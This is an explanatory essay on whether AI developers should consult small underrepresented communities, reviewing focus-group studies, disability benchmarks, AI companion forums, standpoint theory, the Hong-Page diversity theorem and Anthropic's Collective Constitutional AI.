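The team ended up with 38 rules and compared them with published rules for Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the share of each set that fell into five of the ten categories. Some rules counted in more than one category.

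| Type of rule | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be humble about what it knows | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Be factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Avoid harm | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Respect human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

Existential risk also appeared in Claude's rules but never came up in the focus groups. This is weak evidence that participants didn't care about it, because they were discussing conversations about subjects such as the gender pay gap and the cost of a PhD, which gave them little reason to mention it. The choice of conversations may also explain why they asked for impartiality so often, since the team had looked for ambiguous examples of bias.

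It's also unclear how much the differences stem from marginalisation. Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences are often dismissed may especially want AI not to dismiss them, but acknowledge that this is conjecture. They held no focus groups with people outside the four communities. White men might also have asked for impartiality, in which case the study found a difference between developers and the public. Women are half the population, so a general survey is unlikely to miss them.

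All four communities wanted factual answers with reliable sources. Truthfulness was also the most common request in the 1,500 written answers that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed, so a larger sample could have found this preference. The discussions revealed more about what participants considered an adequate answer. When a chatbot attributed the shortage of African Americans in technology to unequal access to computers, one participant called this "partly correct" but objected that it ignored how states underserve Black schools. A survey that counted requests for truthfulness would not have captured that objection.

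Researchers have since used community discussions to create tests for AI models. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) builds on STELA and similar work to evaluate health chatbots. Its team gathered data from a community and worked with health experts to decide what the test should measure.

### Disabled people as judges of chatbots

In *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), 56 disabled people in 19 focus groups talked to a chatbot, beginning with prompts such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities doing their job". They rarely found the replies blatantly offensive, but more often recognised subtle stereotypes from their own lives, such as disabled people who exist to inspire others or need a nondisabled person to save them.

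The team's follow-up survey asked whether replies were toxic, hateful or insulting, which were standard questions in earlier research. In a pilot, people labelled replies as stereotyped more often than as toxic or hateful, so the team added a question about stereotypes, without which the chatbot might have looked nearly harmless.

Automated tests can have the same weakness. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) compared ratings of 200 social media comments, most of them prejudiced against disabled people. Software for detecting toxic language gave the prejudiced comments an average of 2.46 out of 10, while 130 disabled people gave them 7.07. Part of the gap may come from the scales, because some of this software estimates how likely people are to find a comment toxic rather than how toxic it is. The comparison is also between people and software, so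 it does not show that disabled people notice more than other people do.

Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) drew up 12 categories of harm for *DisaBench*, using the findings of Gadiraju's focus groups and their own workshops with more than 100 disabled people. They then tested three models with 175 prompts. Many were ordinary questions, and 13.9% of the replies to these were harmful. For example, when asked how a blind person can cook an egg, one model suggested touching the hot pan.

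Four evaluators with disabilities judged the 525 replies, with two judging each one. They disagreed on 143 replies, or 27.2%. Average kappa was 0.31, and on pity it was 0.09, barely better than chance. A fifth person settled the disputes and ruled 57 of those replies harmful. These were nearly half of the 124 replies the study counted as harmful, so the overall rate depends heavily on one person's judgement. The evaluators also tended to give the highest harm ratings to categories connected with their own disabilities. One or two disabled people on a panel may therefore identify real problems without being able to judge how serious they are for others.

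Autistic people interviewed for *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) also had mixed opinions when they looked at how an AI's advice changed after a user disclosed being autistic. One thought some of the changed advice was more helpful than harmful, while others saw stereotypes in it. Another objected that the AI "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Advice based on a stereotype that was accurate for most autistic people would still be bad for the rest.

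### Interviews, a survey and 41,867 Reddit entries

*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* shows how small and large sources can serve different purposes. The researchers collected 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments, mainly to learn what people in an AI companionship forum discussed and how this changed over time. The forum's tone had been getting more positive, but it began to get more negative after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Complaints about model changes and advice on coping with them made up a third of the discussions in the whole dataset.

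The 13 interviews helped explain why. Some people had relied on their companion for emotional support, so a sudden change of manner felt like losing a safe place. Many described using particular words to bring back the companion's old personality, and some had moved it to another company's model. Few general surveys would ask about this, because their designers would have to know about it first.

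The survey of 43 people found views that did not show in the overall trend on Reddit. One respondent welcomed GPT-5 because the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". The researchers say the survey is not meant to generalise.

Recruiting even 43 people was difficult. The survey drew 502 responses, but the team removed most as spam, such as those that named the companion "ChatGPT", then removed others that seemed implausible or careless. Researchers can check every answer by hand in a small study, but they may exclude a sincere person whose relationship doesn't fit their expectations.

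Eight of the 13 interviewees volunteered that they were neurodivergent, and several called it a key reason why AI companionship worked for them. This link is worth exploring in a larger survey, but the interviews can't show how many companion users are neurodivergent. Such counts can be misleading. Eleven of the 13 interviewees were women, for example, whereas 54% of companion users in the Elon University survey were men. The comparison is rough because the Elon survey defined companionship much more broadly, but it would still be a mistake to infer from the interviews that most people who turn to AI for company are women.

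### Studies that added less

It's hard to find a clear case of a small study misjudging how common a view is, because someone would have to measure the same view in a representative sample of the same community. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), a study of how AI image generators depict people who are not cisgender, shows how such a mistake could happen. It surveyed 35 such people, of whom 30 were white, 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia, and all had some familiarity with AI. Their complaints about the images may be sound, but a percentage based on their answers would mostly describe white Western people. That could matter a lot, because race was associated with attitudes to AI in the Michigan survey.

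Other small studies partly repeat what surveys have already shown. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports that queer artists disliked generative AI and avoided using it. The paper calls this "to be expected", given earlier evidence that trans, nonbinary and disabled Americans view AI more negatively. Its more useful finding is that the artists were more comfortable with AI for support work, a distinction that a general question about attitudes to AI would have missed.

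*I had nobody to turn to* (2026) also begins with evidence that trans and nonbinary people are more negative about AI, but examines why LGBTQ+ people use or avoid chatbots for advice on health and relationships. That makes better use of a small sample than asking again whether they like AI.

### Testing what a small study adds

None of these studies directly measured how much an AI system improves when its developers listen to a small community. Bergman and colleagues write that it "remains to be seen" whether community rules prevent harm better than developers' own. Phutane and colleagues cite the closest evidence, a study by Goyal and colleagues. It found that models for detecting toxic language improved when African American or queer people had labelled the examples. This supports including these groups, though whether a model has improved depends partly on whose judgements researchers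 use to score it.

Researchers could test whether a community study finds problems that other research misses by asking 51 blind users and 51 other users the same questions and listing the problems that only one group raised. They could then ask a new, randomly chosen group of blind users which of these problems they had experienced. Choosing participants from the community was worthwhile if many in the new group had experienced problems that only the first 51 blind users mentioned, but it added little if the other 51 users had raised nearly all the same problems.

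To test STELA's rules, a developer could train one version of a model with them and another with its own rules, then ask new members of the four communities, and people outside them, to rate both versions without knowing which is which. The test should include conversations on subjects the focus groups never discussed, because rules written in response to biased answers about race and gender may not help with medical advice or privacy.

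## What are the arguments for hearing small underrepresented groups, and how strong are they?

People usually give three reasons why AI developers should listen to a small community: surveys miss its members, its members know things other people don't, and AI affects them more than most people. Each reason supports a different kind of study, though advocates often treat them as one argument.

### The statistical argument

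1. A survey leaves out a group.
2. The group's views differ from everyone else's.
3. Therefore the survey's result for the whole population is wrong, and researchers need to include the group to correct it.

The size of the error depends on the group's share of the population, w:

**error = w × (share of everyone else who hold the view − share of the group who hold it)**

The difference in brackets can't exceed 100 percentage points, and it reaches 100 only if everyone in the group disagrees with everyone outside it. Leaving out a group that makes up 1% of the population therefore moves the total by at most one point. In a more realistic case, where 70% of the group and 30% of other users want fewer restrictions, the true figure is 30.4% and a survey that leaves the group out would give 30%, a difference too small to lead any developer to build a different model.

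The argument is much stronger for large groups. If a survey leaves out the 60% of a country's adults who have never used AI, and their views differ from those of users by 20 points, the result is 12 points off. Small groups can also add up if a survey misses them for the same reason. A badly designed web form might exclude blind people, people with tremors and people who read poorly, and they might all have similar complaints about technology.

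Even a 1% group can matter a lot when researchers are counting a rare harm. Suppose an AI model has seriously harmed 30% of the group and 0.1% of everyone else. A survey that left out the group would give a rate of 0.1% when the true rate was about 0.4%. It would miss three-quarters of the people harmed, or about 60,000 people if the model had 20 million users.

The statistical argument is a weak reason to interview 51 deliberately chosen people, because their answers can't be used to estimate the missing percentage. It better supports improving the sampling frame or oversampling the underrepresented group.

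### The epistemic argument

"Epistemic" means relating to knowledge.

1. What people experience and notice depends partly on their position in society.
2. Members of some small groups have therefore learned things about AI that developers and most other users don't know.
3. Developers need some of this knowledge to make good decisions.
4. Therefore developers should ask these people, however few they are.

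The size of the group matters much less for finding faults. If one blind applicant finds that an online test won't work with a screen reader, the test has that fault however many blind applicants there are.

The best-known defence of the first two premises is standpoint theory, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces to Marxist feminist work in the social sciences in the 1970s. The philosopher Sandra Harding, one of its main proponents, argued that research that starts from women's lives can produce less partial and less distorted knowledge. Alison Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls the theory's central claim the inversion thesis: people at the bottom of a hierarchy may know some things better than the people above them.

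Wylie illustrates this with Blanche, a Black domestic worker in a novel by Barbara Neely, who solves a murder in the rich white family that employs her. The family assumes she is stupid and talks freely in front of her. She also empties their bins, compares notes with other people who know white households from the inside, and has learned to read employers well because her living depends on it. Unlike the family members, she has no reason to protect the family's good opinion of itself. People who have to work around an app's faults every day may have similar advantages over its designers.

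Blanche illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it, because a novelist can make her heroine right. Wylie also gives a real example from archaeology, where women raised neglected questions about women and gender when they entered the field in larger numbers. Nearly half of those at the first conference on the subject, in 1989, denied any affiliation with feminism. Wylie suggests that being women in a male-dominated field had made some of them notice what others took for granted.

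According to Wylie and Sismondo's *Standpoint Theory*, the two main criticisms of the theory are that it treats all members of an oppressed group as essentially alike and that it gives them too much authority. Wylie replies that a viable standpoint theory must reject both ideas. Oppressed people don't automatically know better, and they often lack access to education and information. For example, factory workers on the Mexican border may know exactly how managers get more work out of them without knowing why the company moved there from West Virginia.

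A person's position can make some things harder to know. Blind users can't check an AI's description against the picture, so they are poor sources on how often descriptions are accurate, although they are good sources on what they need from a description.

Another critic, Susan Hekman, objected that standpoint theorists had never shown why starting from oppressed people's lives should produce more objective knowledge. Wylie answers that we can judge what oppressed people say by ordinary standards, such as whether it fits the evidence and explains what happened, and that some social positions help with some questions. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument less general. Researchers can't assume that a community knows something useful about AI, so they have to ask its members and check what they say.

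Many standpoint theorists also hold that belonging to a group isn't enough to give someone a standpoint. Under what Milanovich describes as the achievement thesis, people have to gain one by struggling against a dominant ideology. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright has argued against this requirement. The dispute affects recruitment, because if insight requires political awareness, researchers should look for activists, despite the bias this brings. For practical problems, such as an unlabelled button or a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding a stammer, ordinary experience is probably enough.

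Disagreement within a group is less damaging to the epistemic argument than it may seem. If half of a group's members find a chatbot's tone patronising and the other half like it, developers learn that one tone won't suit everyone. The disagreement is a problem only for someone who wants to report a single view for the whole group.

### Being believed and having the words

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways a group can know something and still fail to communicate it.

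*Testimonial injustice* is giving someone's word less credence because of prejudice. For example, an AI company might dismiss a report that its chatbot encouraged a delusion, even with the transcript attached, because the sender has a psychiatric diagnosis. The remedy is to judge the report by the same standards as anyone else's, not to accept it automatically. Doubting a small study isn't always prejudiced. A researcher who would reject an estimate based on 51 hand-picked people, whoever they were, is making a reasonable point about sampling.

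*Hermeneutical injustice* happens when people lack shared concepts for their own experience because society has paid too little attention to people like them. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment. Before the term existed, women who left jobs because of it struggled to explain why, even to themselves.

Hermeneutical injustice is the stronger reason to do a small study, because interviewing more people doesn't help if the codebook has no category for an experience. A few dozen people who talk at length, especially to each other, are more likely to work out what they have in common. Wylie (2011), in *What Knowers Know Well*, connects such injustices with a 1999 report on the status of women in MIT's School of Science. She argues that standpoint theory helps explain how people came to understand the kind of discrimination the report described.

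### Does diversity trump ability?

Some people defend consulting varied groups with a mathematical result. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page found that a randomly selected team could beat a team of the best individual performers. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation:

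1. A problem is a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Higher points are better solutions.
2. A problem solver is a simple program with three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as 12, 4 and 5. It moves 12 points ahead if that point is higher, then tries 4 and 5 in the same way, and repeats until none of the three leads higher.
3. A team works as a relay. Each program starts where the previous one got stuck, and they continue until none of them can find a higher point.

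Over 1,000 random circles, the nine best programs reached an average height of 92.53 as a team, while nine randomly chosen ones reached 94.82. The random team did better 97.6% of the time. The best programs tended to resemble each other. On one circle, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their numbers, so adding more of them gave the team few new ways to find a higher point.

Hong and Page also published a theorem, and Page later wrote that the claim that diversity trumps ability was as true as 1 + 1 = 2. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), showed that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It assumes that every problem solver sometimes gets stuck, that all of them together never do, and that several copies of one solver are no better than one. It then compares a team that includes every kind of solver with a team of copies of the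 best one, so the assumptions guarantee that the first team wins.

Thompson thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, since teams she had made as diverse as possible did worse than the typical random team. Grim and colleagues disagree, because later work found diverse teams that regularly beat random ones. They also note that the theorem's missing condition is easy to add. The problem they found is that the "best" programs on a random circle are just lucky, so their success doesn't carry over to the next circle. When neighbouring points have similar heights, success does carry over, as it does for real experts, and teams of experts usually beat more diverse ones.

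Other critics agree that the result proves little in general. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models don't reliably show when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) constructs a similar theorem in which ability beats diversity. It also disputes the political theorist Hélène Landemore's use of the original theorem to defend democracy.

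Even if the result were secure, it would be weak support for a community study. The successful team was drawn at random, not chosen from marginalised groups. Its members differed in how they searched, which is not the same as differing in race or disability. They also agreed completely on which points were higher, whereas people who argue about what an AI should refuse often disagree about what counts as a better answer. The result is more relevant to a team looking for faults everyone would recognise, such as wrong medical doses.

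### Who gets into the room

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to how people put standpoint theory into practice. During a phone call, a journalist once offered to hand him a story because she didn't know what it was like to be Black. But he hadn't grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. US immigration law had favoured skilled workers like his parents, which helped him get into advanced classes and eventually become a professor. He writes that if he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone.

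Táíwò argues that people often reach positions of influence because they differ from those they are then asked to represent. Deferring to them can lead to *elite capture*, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. A blind lawyer who advises an AI company may have an excellent screen reader, an assistant and a good income. She can report faults that sighted staff have missed, but she may not think of the problems of a blind man who shares an old phone with his brother.

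This is a strong objection to treating a few members as the voice of a group, but it doesn't justify ignoring them. Táíwò accepts standpoint theory's basic ideas and thinks deference often improves on what came before. He wants institutions that gather information from people who are not yet part of the discussion, and gives the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, as an example.

In 2014, Flint changed its water source, and within a month residents reported that their water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. Residents found scientists with laboratories, handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and showed that the agency's report was fraudulent. They had noticed the problem first, but they needed measurements to prove what it was. It didn't matter whether the people who first complained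 were typical of Flint, because anyone could test the water.

### The democratic argument

1. People have a claim to a say in decisions that seriously affect them.
2. Some decisions about AI seriously affect the members of small groups.
3. Therefore decision-makers owe them a hearing, whatever their number.

A small group's claim to a hearing would hold even if the group knew nothing new and had no effect on any average. Tim Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026), argues that AI governance will lack legitimacy without public participation, and that the communities most affected should help set its goals and limits. He also predicts better policy and less public backlash, but the claim to a hearing doesn't depend on those consequences.

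The main objection is that everyone should count equally. Suppose a panel of 100 people reserves ten seats for a group that makes up 1% of the population. Each member of the group then has about 11 times as much influence as anyone outside it. One answer is that people with more at stake should have more influence, which is plausible in extreme cases. A rule about how a chatbot responds to suicidal users matters far more to those users than to someone who uses it to fix spreadsheets. But nearly every group can claim high stakes, and there is no neutral way to measure them.

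Whoever runs the process therefore has a lot of power. An AI company that wants looser limits on emotional conversations could invite people who were devastated when an AI companion's manner changed, while one that wants tighter limits could invite parents whose children came to harm after confiding in a chatbot. Both groups are small and seriously affected, so either company could truthfully say it had listened to those with the most at stake.

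Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing their criteria before they recruit, letting groups they haven't thought of apply, and inviting people who are likely to disagree. It also helps to separate hearings from votes, so that a small group can present its case and receive a reasoned answer without having more than its share of votes. The democratic argument is most defensible in this form, though a hearing achieves little if the developer is free to ignore it.

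### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI model. A constitution in this sense is a list of principles used in training, where another model judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they got from public opinion to principles:

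1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography.
2. Participants voted on at least 30 statements and could then add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. Moderators removed statements that were duplicates, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275.
4. The team used a platform called Polis to sort participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and ranked the statements by how widely both groups agreed with them.
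5. It kept the highest-ranked statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and merged them into 75 principles.

The ranking used a measure called *group-aware consensus*. With two groups, this is:

**consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree**

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get in. If the groups are the same size, this works out as follows:

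| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall support | Consensus | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.72 | No |
| 99% | 50% | 74.5% | 0.50 | No |

The formula stops a large opinion group from overruling the other one, but it does little for a community that makes up 1% of participants. Suppose all ten of its members oppose a statement that 90% of everyone else supports. Even if all ten are in the same opinion group, the score falls only from 0.81 to 0.79, and the statement still gets in. Typically, only one or two of the ten would even have voted on a given statement, because the 275 remaining statements received at most 139 votes each on average.

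Statements that only a minority backed had no influence on the model. Some were eccentric, such as the proposal that AI should be an ordained minister. Others reflected a real conflict, such as whether to put the common good or individual liberty first. Leaving out a rule that most people reject is reasonable. But someone who passes because a statement doesn't concern them lowers its score as much as someone who disagrees, so the formula can't distinguish an unpopular rule from a need that few people have and nobody minds meeting. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and giving the more popular ones more weight in training.

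The statistical argument supports a different criticism of the project, which admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) explains that participants in earlier trials without this filter were confused and submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But that left 42% who hadn't, and the filter would also have excluded many who had. If the excluded 42% differed from the rest by 20 points on some statement, leaving them out would shift the result by about 8 points, far more than leaving out any 1% group could.

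The project offers some support for the epistemic argument. Participants proposed that AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention, and this was among the final 75 principles. A majority can evidently support a small group's needs once someone has raised them. It isn't known whether disabled people proposed the principle, because Huang and colleagues chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. The model trained on the public's principles also showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine social categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. That test measures stereotypes, so it doesn't show whether disabled people found the model easier to use.

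The project met the democratic argument's standard of equal weight well, since everyone who took part could propose statements and vote, but only Americans could take part. Anthropic's own constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer societies. One example statement shown to participants was that AI should respect non-Western perspectives, and another was that it should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. None of these principles or statements is among the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, although the public did ask the model to accept people of all races and religions. People in Lagos or Jakarta might have wanted more than that.

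The organisers had considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. That would have brought in more people who knew both the technology and what it is like to be in a minority. It would also have been a clear case of Táíwò's problem, because people who work in AI are much more advantaged than most members of the groups they would have seemed to represent.

### Choosing people for what they know

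In 2026, Anthropic deliberately selected whom to consult. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company wanted to learn how good character forms and hoped the conversations might inform Claude's constitution, training and testing.

At one meeting, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure. This led to an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. When the tool was part of Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing.

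This is a good example of the epistemic argument, because the idea's value doesn't depend on how many people share it. A vote among 1,000 Americans probably wouldn't have produced it. But Anthropic chose these people for their learning, not because AI had harmed them or surveys had missed them. A bishop may have thought deeply about conscience but know little about why a member of his church asks a chatbot for advice. The consultations also do little to satisfy the democratic argument, since Anthropic decides whom to invite and what to do with their advice. It plans to meet legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next, which will add expertise but won't necessarily reach the people most affected.

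For *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues recruited 12 ordinary users through their academic networks, all of whom used language models as research assistants. For two weeks, participants kept diaries of moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation. Then, in four workshops of about three hours, they discussed which of their values were at stake and designed ways to respond, such as sliders and maps.

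Participants experienced these moments mostly as unexpected responses, failed tasks or social awkwardness, and less as abstract ethical violations. This suggests a weakness in asking people to vote on general principles. One of the 75 public principles is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which nobody could oppose but gives a model little guidance. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour next time. Some of the 12 also saw refusing to use a model as a way of acting on their values.

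The 12 academics aren't an especially marginalised group, but their proposals avoid part of the conflict between equal weight and special claims. If users can adjust a model while they work, a person with unusual needs can get what she wants without outvoting anyone. This works for things like tone, level of detail or how often the model asks for clarification, but not when the model's answers affect someone else. For example, a blind job applicant can't adjust the AI that an employer uses to assess her.
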